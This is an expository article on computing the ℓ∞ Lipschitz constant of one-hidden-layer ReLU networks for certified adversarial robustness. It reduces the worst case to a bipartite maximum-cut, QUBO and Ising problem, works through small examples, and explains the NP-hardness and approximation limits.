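# The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a neural network as a maximum-cut problem: the reduction, its hardness and the approximations in use

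## What is the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a neural network, and what is it used for?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. It is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). For a neural network, the constant measures worst-case sensitivity. This became a practical concern when researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. An upper bound on K can guarantee that no alteration below a certain size changes the answer, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one.

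The ℓ∞ (read "ell-infinity") norm measures a change in the input by the largest change in any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε to an image may therefore change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. A bound on the ℓ∞ size is a common stand-in for "imperceptible". Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) adopted it for that reason in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, while conceding that imperceptibility is hard to define formally.

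### The network and its gradient

The simplest network for which the question is already difficult has one hidden layer:

f(x) = u·ReLU(Wx + b)

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the 784 pixel brightnesses of a 28 × 28 image. The matrix W has h rows, one for each hidden unit. Each unit takes its own weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (its bias, from the list b), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights u then combine the h results into a single number, the score.

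At any input, each hidden unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off. The activation pattern y is a list of h numbers, 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off. As long as the pattern stays the same, f is a linear function plus a constant. Its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to the d inputs, is Ay, where the matrix A = Wᵀdiag(u) holds the product of the weights along each path from input to output. When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps, so the graph of f consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

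### The true constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient

The true Lipschitz constant of f for ℓ∞ perturbations is the smallest K with

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖∞ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Checking all pairs of inputs is infeasible, but an equivalent description involves only one input at a time. Within a single flat piece with gradient g, a perturbation δ changes the score by g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in absolute value, the score rises most when each coordinate moves by the full ε, upwards where gᵢ is positive and downwards where it is negative. The increase is then ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. With g = (3, −2, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the score rises by 0.55.

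The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, meaning that the ℓ1 norm of a gradient is the largest change in output, to first order, that a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 1 can cause. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and in high dimensions it can be much smaller than the ℓ1 norm. Suppose the output has a slope of 0.1 with respect to each of 784 pixels. The Euclidean norm of that gradient is 2.8, but its ℓ1 norm is 78.4, because the small effects add up when an attacker can change every pixel. Multiplying a Euclidean constant by √d, here √784 = 28, always gives a valid ℓ∞ bound, but Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, regard bounds converted from one norm to another as too loose to be useful in practice.

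For the whole network, K is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient on any flat piece. K is at least this large because a short enough step in the sign direction of a gradient stays on the same piece and changes the score by the gradient's ℓ1 norm times the step's ℓ∞ length. K is no larger because, on each segment of the straight line from x to x′, the score changes by at most the segment's ℓ∞ length times the ℓ1 norm of the local gradient. Adding these changes bounds the total by ‖x′ − x‖∞ times the largest norm on the line. Raghunathan and colleagues use this sum instead of the gradient at x alone, which may be small even if the gradient is large a short distance away.

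The function f has no gradient at its creases. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the formula still holds if the missing gradient is replaced by the limits of the gradients nearby, together with their averages. Software does not always compute one of these values. In their example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. They also showed that the weights for which this error can occur form a set of measure zero, so a network with generic weights avoids it.

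### The formal constant

The patterns y that can occur depend on the inputs and the biases, and finding them is laborious. Most papers therefore use the largest ℓ1 norm of Ay over all 2^h patterns, reachable or not. Wang and colleagues call this the formal global Lipschitz constant, or FGL.

The formal constant is never below the true constant, because it is a maximum over all vectors Ay, and every gradient that the network has at some input is Ay for some pattern y. (The averages at the creases don't raise the true constant, since an average of vectors never has a larger norm than the largest of them.) The two constants can differ even in a tiny network, such as f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has one input and two hidden units. This function again equals x, so its true constant is 1. Here A = (1, 1), and the formal constant is 2, which comes from the pattern with both units on. No input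 produces that pattern, because x would have to be positive and negative at once.

The biases b do not appear in the formal constant, so two networks with the same weights and different biases share it, though their true constants may differ. The formal constant is cruder than the true one, but it gives a simpler problem, with h on–off switches to set and no inputs to track, and any error is an overestimate.

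### Global and local constants

Both constants so far are global because they cover every possible list of d numbers, most of which don't resemble any image the network would be given. A local constant has the same definition but restricts x and x′ to a chosen set, usually the inputs within some ℓ∞ distance R of one particular input. It is never larger than the global constant, and it is often much smaller because many hidden units cannot change state near a given image, which leaves fewer possible gradients.

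A local constant holds only for perturbations that stay within its region, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, cap the guaranteed radius at R, the radius of that region. For example, if a local constant of 200 holds within distance 0.05 of an image, the guarantee stops at 0.05 even if the calculation below would allow a radius of 0.1. One also has to compute a new local constant for every image, whereas a single global constant holds for all inputs.

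Networks with smaller local Lipschitz bounds seem to be less vulnerable to attack. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared an ordinary network with one trained with a penalty on large gradients, using Euclidean perturbations. The second network had smaller certified local bounds, and attacks on it succeeded less often at every perturbation size.

### Certifying a prediction

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. Let c be the predicted class, j any other class, and f_c(x) − f_j(x) the gap between their scores. If K is an upper bound on the gap's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shrink the gap by at most Kε, so class c still scores higher than class j if the gap exceeds Kε. Dividing each gap by its K and taking the smallest result gives a certified radius, and no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than this radius changes the prediction. Weng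 and colleagues prove this for any network whose gaps are Lipschitz, and for the other common ways of measuring a perturbation.

The K in this argument has to be a Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. With one hidden layer this requires no extra theory, because the difference is a network of the same form, with the same hidden layer and with output weights equal to those of class c minus those of class j. Ten classes give 45 such pairs. It takes less computation to find a single Lipschitz constant L that holds for every individual score. But then the winning score may fall by Lε while the rival rises by Lε, so the gap has to exceed 2Lε. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that this factor of 2 cannot be improved if only L is known. In the Euclidean case the factor is √2, which follows from the general formula of Luo, McDermott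 and O'Riordan (2026) in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Code carried over from Euclidean work without changing the factor would therefore issue invalid ℓ∞ certificates.

Suppose the gap has Lipschitz constant K = 425 and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. A perturbation of 8/255, or eight grey levels, can then change the gap by at most 425 × 8/255 ≈ 13.3. An image classified with a gap of 20 is safe against it, and against any perturbation below 20/425 ≈ 0.047, or twelve grey levels. At eight levels, the bound does not certify an image with a gap of 10. The value 425 is realistic for a small digit classifier, but Wang and colleagues obtained it for a single class score. If two scores each had that constant and nothing more were known, the same perturbation could change the gap by nearly 27.

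There may be no attack on the second image even though it lacks a certificate. K is the network's steepest rate of change over all inputs, which may occur far from this image, and the value used for K may itself be an overestimate. Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability because a network can be hard to fool even when nobody can prove it. They also point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

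The share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a large enough certified radius is a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy under attack. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, that misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. They certified that no attack, known or unknown, that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. The same inequality has other uses. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses it to detect tampered inputs, and Jordan and Dimakis mention certifying that a model treats similar people similarly.

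### Lower bounds, upper bounds and estimates

For a small network, the formal constant can be found by trying every pattern. Sixteen hidden units have 65,536 patterns, which a computer can try in seconds, but 256 units have about 10⁷⁷. Faster searches exist, but computing either constant exactly is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". Here "fast" and "quickly" mean in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, so the running time of the known exact methods can grow extremely rapidly with the size of the network.

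In practice, people work with upper or lower bounds on the constant K, and a certificate needs an upper bound. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient at any input is a lower bound on K. Taking the largest norm over a million inputs gives a better lower bound, but it doesn't give an upper bound. Suppose that the true constant of a gap is 425 and the largest norm found by sampling is 300. Using 300 in the certificate would declare a gap of 10 safe at eight grey levels, since 300 × 8/255 is about 9.4, but the true constant allows a change of 13.3.

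Random sampling underestimates the constant, and it is hard to tell from the samples alone by how much. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) compares sampling with a directed search on networks that process sequences. Sampling always found the smaller value, and the shortfall grew with the length of the sequence. The directed search also gives only a lower bound, but a lower bound limits how much an upper bound can overestimate the constant. At length 1, the certified upper bound was less than 1% above the value found by the search, so the two bounds determine the constant to within 1%.

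Some methods produce an estimate that may be above or below the true value, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, samples gradients around an input, fits a statistical distribution to the largest norms, and extrapolates to estimate the maximum. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that CLEVER overstates the safe radius when a network masks its gradients, so that slopes near the data are a poor guide to how sharply the score changes farther away. Such an estimate may still help in comparing networks, but it does not certify their robustness.

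For any activation pattern y, the ℓ1 norm of Ay is a lower bound on the formal constant. It can exceed the true constant because the pattern may be unreachable, as in the two-unit example, where it gave 2 and the true constant was 1. It is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true constant only if someone has shown that no other pattern gives a larger value. If a search over patterns stops early, its result may therefore be above or below the true constant, even when it is close to the maximum over patterns.

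## How does finding the worst case become a maximum-cut problem?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. In the maximum-cut problem, or max-cut, each edge has a number called its weight, and the task is to split the nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest possible total weight. Finding the formal constant of a network with one hidden layer is a max-cut problem. The nodes are the input coordinates, the hidden units and one extra node, and the weights come from the matrix A.

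A network with two inputs and three hidden units is small enough to check each step by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

Its output weights are all 1, so A = Wᵀdiag(u) is simply the transpose of W. The first row of A, for input x₁, is (2, 1, −1), and the second, for x₂, is (1, −2, 1). Each column is the gradient that one hidden unit contributes when it is on, and Ay adds up the columns of the units that are on. Three units have eight patterns:

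| Units on | Gradient Ay | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, −1) | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| all three | (2, 0) | 2 |

The formal constant is 4, which comes from the pattern with only the first two units on. The input (1, 0) produces that pattern, so the true constant is also 4 here. Turning on the third unit as well would halve the norm, because its slopes partly cancel those of the other two. Such cancellations make the problem difficult in larger networks, since whether turning on a unit increases the norm depends on which others are on.

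### Two sets of switches

The ℓ1 norm contains absolute values, which are awkward to optimise over. They disappear if one writes ‖Ay‖₁ as the change that the best perturbation of size 1 causes, which is the maximum of sᵀAy over all vectors s with entries +1 or −1. Hence

formal constant = max sᵀAy, over s in {−1, 1}^d and y in {0, 1}^h.

Here sᵢ = +1 raises input i and sᵢ = −1 lowers it. In the example, the gradient (3, −1) has signs s = (1, −1), and sᵀAy = 3 + 1 = 4.

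For a fixed s, sᵀAy is linear in each yⱼ, so one can move any fractional yⱼ to 0 or to 1 without lowering the total. The maximum over the cube [0, 1]^h therefore occurs at a corner. Wang and colleagues include this argument so that the same formula covers smooth activation functions, whose slopes lie strictly between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the bound shrinks by a factor of four for the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4.

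Either set of variables determines the best choice of the other. Given y, the best s matches the signs of Ay. Given s, unit j should be on exactly when the j-th entry of Aᵀs is positive. It is therefore enough to search over the smaller set. Punnen, Sripratak and Karapetyan (2012) observe this for all problems of this form in *The bipartite unconstrained 0-1 quadratic programming problem*. The example has four sign vectors and eight on/off patterns. For s = (1, −1), Aᵀs is (1, 3, −2), so units 1 and 2 should be on, and the value is 1 + 3 = 4. A network with ten inputs and a thousand hidden units has 1,024 sign vectors to try. For an image classifier with hundreds of inputs and hundreds of hidden units, neither search is feasible.

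### The extra variable

A cut puts every node in one of two groups, and +1 and −1 are natural labels for the groups. The signs s already have this form but the pattern y does not. Let tⱼ = +1 if unit j is on and −1 if it is off, so that y = (1 + t)/2, where 1 stands for the vector of ones. Then

sᵀAy = ½ sᵀA(t + 1) = ½ (sᵀAt + sᵀA1).

The first term is a sum of products sᵢaᵢⱼtⱼ, each involving two labels. The second involves only one label at a time. In the example, the vector of row sums A1 is (2, 0), so sᵀA1 is 2s₁. An edge of a graph joins two nodes, so a term with only one label does not correspond to an edge.

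Wang and colleagues solve this by adding a variable τ, also +1 or −1, and replacing A(t + 1) with A(t + τ1). When τ = 1, the expression is the same as before. When τ = −1, reversing the signs of s, t and τ together makes τ equal to 1 and leaves the total unchanged, because every term multiplies two of these variables. Adding τ therefore cannot raise the maximum.

Write B for the matrix A with the column A1 appended. The expression to maximise is then ½ sᵀB(t, τ), with +1/−1 variables throughout. The maximum of sᵀB(t, τ) is by definition the ∞→1 norm of B. Hence

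formal constant = ½ ‖B‖∞→1.

In the example, B has rows (2, 1, −1, 2) and (1, −2, 1, 0). With s = (1, −1), t = (1, 1, −1) and τ = 1, the first row contributes 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 and the second contributes −(1 − 2 − 1 + 0) = 2. The total is 8, and half of that is 4, which matches the table.

Raghunathan and colleagues had already taken nearly the same steps in 2018, with a shift of variables and an additional coordinate, and remarked that the result resembles max-cut. The matrix printed in their paper links the additional coordinate to the hidden units, using the column sums of A, but by the preceding line of their derivation it should be linked to the inputs, using the row sums. For the one-unit network ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose constant is 2, maximising with the printed matrix gives 1, which is not an upper bound. Wang and colleagues use the row sums when they compare the two formulations, which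 then agree.

### The graph

The graph has the input coordinates on the left, and the hidden units and the extra node on the right. An edge of weight aᵢⱼ joins input i to hidden unit j, and an edge whose weight is the sum of row i of A joins input i to the extra node. The graph is bipartite, meaning that every edge joins a node on one side to a node on the other. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 256 hidden units, the graph has 1,041 nodes and up to 201,488 edges.

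Now give each node its label, +1 or −1, and let the labels define the two groups. An edge of weight b between nodes with equal labels contributes +b to sᵀB(t, τ). If the labels differ, it contributes −b. So the sum equals the weight of all uncut edges minus the weight of all cut edges, and therefore

sᵀB(t, τ) = (total weight of all edges) − 2 × (weight of the cut).

Punnen and colleagues prove this identity and use it to show that every problem of this bilinear form is a max-cut problem on a bipartite graph, and vice versa. Because the total weight is fixed, maximizing the left side means minimizing the weight of the cut, which is max-cut with every weight negated.

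In the example, the best labelling puts input 1, units 1 and 2 and the extra node in one group, and input 2 and unit 3 in the other. The cut edges are input 1 to unit 3 (weight −1), input 2 to unit 1 (weight 1), and input 2 to unit 2 (weight −2). Input 2 has no edge to the extra node because its row sum is 0. The cut weighs −2 and all the edges together weigh 4, which gives 4 − 2 × (−2) = 8 again. In the worst case, the hidden units in the same group as the extra node are on and the others are off, and the attacker raises the inputs in that group and lowers the rest.

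The total weight of the graph is twice the sum S of all the entries of A, because the extra node's edges repeat the row sums. Halving the identity gives a compact formula:

formal constant = S + (maximum cut of the graph with negated weights).

Here S = 2 and the maximum cut is also 2. Putting all the nodes in one group gives an empty cut, which corresponds to having every unit on and raising every input. The value for that choice is S, and the maximum cut measures how much larger the worst-case value is.

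Negating the weights is optional. In a bipartite graph, moving every input to the opposite group turns each cut edge into an uncut edge and vice versa, so one can keep the original weights and subtract S from the maximum cut. In the example, the maximum cut with the original weights is 6, and the formal constant is 6 − 2 = 4. Because of this subtraction, an approximate method's percentage guarantee for the cut does not carry over unchanged to the constant. A cut that falls 10% short of 6 is off by 0.6, which is 15% of the formal constant.

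### The same problem as a QUBO and in Ising form

Many solvers, including most of the quantum ones, expect their input in one of two standard forms. A QUBO (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation) asks for the best value of a quadratic function of 0/1 variables. To get one, keep the pattern y as it is and convert the signs instead, with sᵢ = 2zᵢ − 1 and zᵢ equal to 0 or 1:

sᵀAy = 2zᵀAy − cᵀy,

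where c lists the column sums of A. A QUBO may contain terms with a single variable, so it needs no extra variable, and d + h binary variables suffice. With c = (3, −1, 0), the example asks for the maximum of

4z₁y₁ + 2z₁y₂ − 2z₁y₃ + 2z₂y₁ − 4z₂y₂ + 2z₂y₃ − 3y₁ + y₂.

At z = (1, 0) and y = (1, 1, 0), this is 4 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 4. Using a solver that minimises requires reversing all the signs.

The Ising form comes from the physics of magnets. Its +1/−1 variables are called spins, and the goal is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy, the ground state. Reversing the sign of the objective turns it into an energy:

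E(s, t) = −½ sᵀAt − ½ sᵀA1.

The first term couples each input spin to each hidden spin with strength aᵢⱼ/2. The second term acts on each input spin separately, like an external magnetic field, with a strength equal to half its row sum. In the example, the energy is lowest at s = (1, −1) and t = (1, 1, −1), where the couplings contribute −3 and the field contributes −1. The minimum energy is therefore −4, which is the negative of the formal constant.

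The extra node of the graph can also be read physically as a spin that carries the field. *From Maximum Cut to Maximum Independent Set* (2024) describes the same step for any Ising problem. An auxiliary node 0 is connected to the other nodes with weights given by the field, and the ground state becomes a maximum cut of the enlarged graph. In the Lipschitz problem only the input spins feel a field, so the auxiliary node has edges only to the inputs and the graph stays bipartite. The close relationship between Ising problems and max-cut explains why max-cut is a common test for QUBO solvers. Shaglel, Kirsch and colleagues (2025) chose it for *A comprehensive benchmark of an Ising machine on the Max-Cut problem* because it captures the main complexity of QUBO problems.

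### Where the difficulty comes from

Max-cut is NP-hard for graphs in general, but trivial on a bipartite graph with only positive weights, because putting the left-hand nodes in one group and the right-hand nodes in the other cuts every edge. For a network, this case arises when every entry of A is positive. Switching on any unit then increases every coordinate of the gradient, so the worst pattern has all units on and the formal constant is S. Punnen and colleagues conclude that the bipartite problem is interesting only when the weights have mixed signs. They add that many approximation algorithms for max-cut assume nonnegative weights, so those algorithms can't be applied here without further argument.

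Mixed signs are necessary for difficulty but not sufficient, because the signs must also conflict. The matrix of the one-unit network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) contains a 1 and a −1, but replacing x₂ with −x₂ makes both entries positive without changing the constant. A signed graph is balanced, meaning its signs do not conflict, if every cycle contains an even number of negative edges. One can then label the nodes so that every positive edge joins equal labels and every negative edge joins opposite labels. This labelling makes every term of the sum positive, so the maximum is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Learning structural balance of graphs from quantum spectral features* (2026) notes that an algorithm can test for balance in time proportional to the size of the graph.

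The example is not balanced, because the cycle from input 1 to unit 1 to input 2 to unit 2 and back has weights 2, 1, −2 and 1, only one of which is negative. No labelling can therefore satisfy all four edges. The best labelling violates only the edge between input 2 and unit 1, which has weight 1. The absolute weights in B add up to 10, and the violated edge contributes −1 instead of +1, so the maximum is 10 − 2 = 8.

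The frustration index of an unbalanced graph is the smallest number of edges whose signs must change to make it balanced. In the example, it is 1. Computing the index is much harder than testing for balance. According to *On the maximum and negative frustration indices of graphs* (2026), if every edge is negative, the index is the number of edges left out of a maximum cut, so computing it is NP-hard. The Lipschitz problem is a weighted version, where the goal is to find the labelling whose violated edges have the least total absolute weight.

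Between these extremes, the difficulty depends on how widely the conflicting signs are spread. Punnen and colleagues measure this by k, the smallest number of rows and columns whose deletion removes every negative entry from the matrix. Each of the 2^k ways to fix the variables of those rows and columns leaves a problem with only nonnegative products, which fast minimum-cut algorithms can solve. Trying them all is fast if k grows no faster than the logarithm of the matrix size, but the problem is NP-hard if k may grow like any fixed root of the size. *Easy and difficult objective functions for max cut* (McCormick, Rao and Rinaldi, 2003) reaches a similar conclusion for general graphs. It classifies problems by the signs of the weights alone, and the number that separates easy from hard is the size of the largest set of positive edges that share no nodes. After the weights of the Lipschitz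 graph are negated, the positive edges are those with negative entries in B. In a bipartite graph, the largest set of positive edges that share no nodes is the same size as the smallest set of nodes that touches every positive edge, so the two criteria are essentially the same.

In the example, k is 2 because the entries −1 and −2 share neither a row nor a column. In a trained network, both signs would probably be scattered throughout A, so k would be nearly as large as the smaller of d and h, and the shortcut would save little.

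Ignoring the signs gives an upper bound that is easy to compute. The ℓ1 norm of any gradient Ay is at most the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A, which is 8 in the example. Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks*, call this sum the 1-path-norm, because each entry of A belongs to one path through the network. They prove that it never exceeds an older bound, the product of one norm for each layer. For a network with a single output, the norm of the first layer is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row of W, here 3, and the norm of the second is the sum of the absolute output weights, also 3. The product is 9. It is larger than 8 because it uses the largest row norm for every unit, while the third unit's row, (−1, 1), has a norm of only 2. Both bounds are at least twice the formal constant because neither accounts for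 cancellation.

### Leaving out the extra node

Maximising sᵀAt directly, without the extra node, gives the ∞→1 norm of A. In the example this norm is 6, attained at s = (1, −1) and t = (1, 1, −1), whereas the correct value is 4. A unit that is off should contribute nothing to the gradient, but its label of −1 makes it contribute its column to At with the sign reversed. With t = (1, 1, −1), At is (3, −1) − (−1, 1) = (4, −2), which is not the gradient of the network under any pattern.

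The error has a limit, though. For every matrix A,

formal constant ≤ ‖A‖∞→1 ≤ 2 × formal constant.

For the left inequality, we write the pattern y that attains the formal constant as (1 + t)/2, where 1 is the all-ones vector and every entry of t is +1 or −1. Then Ay is the average of A1 and At, so its ℓ1 norm is at most the larger of their norms, and neither of those exceeds ‖A‖∞→1. For the right inequality, we split the t that attains ‖A‖∞→1 into two patterns: y⁺ has the units with tⱼ = +1 switched on, and y⁻ has the others. Then At = Ay⁺ − Ay⁻, so its norm is at most ‖Ay⁺‖₁ + ‖Ay⁻‖₁, and neither term exceeds the formal constant.

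Neither inequality can be improved in general. For the earlier two-unit network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the formal constant and the ∞→1 norm of A both equal 2. Changing the minus to a plus gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x, with A = (1, −1). Its formal constant is 1 because the two slopes cancel when both units are on, but the ∞→1 norm of A is still 2. The norm is exactly twice the formal constant whenever every row of A sums to zero, since Ay is then half of At.

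If the solver finds the exact maximum, omitting the node therefore gives a valid upper bound, but one that can be up to twice the formal constant. If the solver stops early, the value may be above or below the constant, and only half of it is certain to be a lower bound. *HiQ-Lip* (He, Xiao and colleagues), a method for quantum hardware, builds its graph from A without the extra node, so the exact optimum of its objective is the ∞→1 norm of A.

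### The cut norm

The literature on approximation algorithms usually states its results for a related quantity, the cut norm. To find the cut norm of A, choose any set of rows and any set of columns, add up the entries where they meet, and take the absolute value. The cut norm is the largest result possible. In the example it is 3, which one gets from row 1 with columns 1 and 2, or from both rows with column 1 alone. Alon and Naor, in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck’s Inequality*, prove that

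cut norm ≤ ‖A‖∞→1 ≤ 4 × cut norm.

The formal constant lies between the cut norm and the ∞→1 norm. Choosing a set of columns is the same as choosing a pattern y. The cut norm then adds up either the positive entries of Ay or the negative ones, whichever have the larger total in absolute value, while the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of both. The formal constant is therefore at least the cut norm and at most twice the cut norm. In the example, the cut norm is 3, the formal constant is 4 and the ∞→1 norm is 6. All three maximise a sum of products of row and column variables. The cut norm uses 0/1 variables for both rows and columns, the formal constant uses +1/−1 for rows and 0/1 for columns, and the ∞→1 norm uses +1/−1 for both. Switching either the rows or the columns from 0/1 to +1/−1 increases the maximum by at most a factor of 2, which accounts for Alon and Naor's factor of 4.

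An extra node makes each conversion exact. Adding the column A1 did this for the hidden units. Wang and colleagues do the same for the inputs by appending a row of column sums, (3, −1, 0) in the example. The new row corresponds to an additional input of the network, whose slope is always the sum of the other slopes. If the positive entries of Ay add up to p and the negative ones to −n, the new ℓ1 norm is p + n + |p − n|, which is twice the larger of p and n. The formal constant of the enlarged network is therefore exactly twice the cut norm of A, or 6 in the example. (Their appendix leaves out the absolute value when it defines the cut norm, but the construction gives the standard version.)

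Khot and Naor (2011), in *Grothendieck-Type Inequalities in Combinatorial Optimization*, append a row and a column to A, chosen so that every row and every column of the new matrix sums to zero. The ∞→1 norm of the new matrix is four times the cut norm of A. In the example, the new matrix has rows (2, 1, −1, −2), (1, −2, 1, 0) and (−3, 1, 0, 2), and its ∞→1 norm is 12. A method that computes or approximates any one of the three quantities for every matrix can therefore do the same for the cut norm, with the same percentage error. Wang and colleagues use this to extend Alon and Naor's hardness results for the cut norm to the formal constant of a neural network.

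## Why is the exact value hard to compute?

A proof that the formal constant is hard to compute has to start from an arbitrary graph and build a network whose constant equals the graph's maximum cut. A fast method for the constant would then solve max-cut quickly and, because max-cut is NP-hard, every problem in NP as well. Writing the constant as a max-cut problem does not prove that it is hard to compute, because many easy problems can also be written that way, and the graphs that come from networks are a special case because they are bipartite.

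Khot and Naor describe proving a hardness result as designing a new algorithm. Their standard example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the vertices of a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Nobody knows how to do this quickly for all graphs, but a fast program for computing the formal constant would make it possible.

### A network for every graph

We can build a network from any connected graph whose edges all have weight 1. We first draw an arrow along each edge, in either direction. The oriented incidence matrix C has one row for each edge and one column for each vertex. Each row has +1 in the column of the vertex where the edge's arrow starts, −1 in the column of the vertex where it ends, and 0 elsewhere. The network has one input per edge, one hidden unit per vertex, hidden weights W = Cᵀ, output weights equal to 1 and no biases. For this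 network, A = C.

Given an activation pattern y, the entry of Cy for an edge from vertex i to vertex j is yᵢ − yⱼ. It is 0 if the two units are in the same state, and +1 or −1 if one is on and the other is off. The ℓ1 norm of Cy is therefore the number of edges between the vertices whose units are on and the vertices whose units are off, which is the size of a cut. Maximising over all patterns gives

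formal constant = maximum cut of the graph.

The smallest interesting case is a triangle with its arrows running round in a circle. The network is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂).

With only the first unit on, the gradient is (1, 0, −1), whose ℓ1 norm is 2. With the first two units on, the gradient is (0, 1, −1), which also has norm 2. By symmetry, every pattern with one or two units on gives the same norm. With all three on or all three off, the gradient is zero. The formal constant is therefore 2. This equals the maximum cut of a triangle, because splitting three vertices into two groups always leaves at least two in the same group, so at most two of the three edges can be cut.

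The true constant of this network is also 2, which we can check with two inputs at an ℓ∞ distance of 1, since f(0, 0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 0, −1) = 2. For a general connected graph, we can treat each input as the amount of water flowing along an edge in the direction of its arrow, with negative numbers for flow against the arrow. The sum entering a hidden unit is then the net outflow from its vertex. The outflows of all the vertices always add up to zero, and in a connected graph, every set of outflows that adds up to zero comes from some input. To produce a pattern with at least one unit on and at least one off, we give every "on" vertex a positive outflow and every "off" vertex a negative one, chosen to add up to zero. The other two patterns, all on and all off, have a gradient of zero, so they don't affect the maximum. Every pattern that could attain the maximum is therefore reachable, and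 the true constant equals the formal one.

The weights of this network are all 1, −1 or 0, so the problem is hard even without very large or very precise numbers. The network is also barely larger than the graph. For example, a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges gives 100 hidden units, 300 inputs and 600 nonzero hidden weights. The network's own graph is bipartite, but this does not make the problem easier, because the signs of its weights can encode any max-cut problem.

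### Two published reductions

This construction adapts two others, one of which is Alon and Naor's reduction from max-cut to the cut norm. Their matrix has two rows for each edge, the row of C and its negative. They needed both because the cut norm counts only the positive entries of Cy or only the negative ones. For the triangle, C alone has a cut norm of 1, while the doubled matrix has a cut norm of 2, which equals the maximum cut. The ∞→1 norm of the doubled matrix is always four times the maximum cut. The formal constant counts entries of both signs, so one row per edge is enough.

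In *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, Li, Liu and You (2026) used the incidence matrix for a problem in control engineering. Some controllers choose each action by solving a small optimisation problem that depends on the current state of the machine. The chosen action is a piecewise linear function of the state, much like the output of a ReLU network, and its Lipschitz constant limits how strongly the controller reacts to an error in measuring the state. Li and colleagues measure changes with the Euclidean norm. Every entry of Cy is 0, 1 or −1, so its squared Euclidean norm is also the number of cut edges, and the constant in their problem is governed by the square root of the maximum cut. The argument that every non-constant pattern is reachable comes from their paper. Unlike the ℓ∞ version, which has one output, their function has several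 outputs and needs a small correction term to make a matrix invertible.

### Approximate answers

The difficulty of computing the exact value would matter little in practice if a fast method could get within 1% of it for every network. Some NP-hard problems allow this. In the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, there is a polynomial-time algorithm for any percentage error above zero. Such a family of algorithms is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme.

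The formal constant has no such scheme unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. This is because Wang and colleagues proved that computing the formal constant is MAX SNP-hard. MAX SNP is a class of problems where the goal is to satisfy as many simple constraints as possible at once. Max-cut belongs to it, because each edge is a constraint that its two ends be in different groups. Every MAX SNP-hard problem has a fixed percentage error that no fast algorithm can beat on all inputs unless P = NP. Li and colleagues use the term APX-hard, which they define by the same property: for some fixed factor above 1, getting within any smaller factor is NP-hard.

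The proof by Wang and colleagues starts from Alon and Naor's doubled matrix and adds the row of column sums, which makes the network's constant exactly twice the cut norm. For the triangle, this gives a network with seven inputs and a constant of 4, while the direct construction gives one with three inputs and a constant of 2. Both steps multiply the answer by a known number, so a percentage error in the constant produces the same percentage error in the maximum cut.
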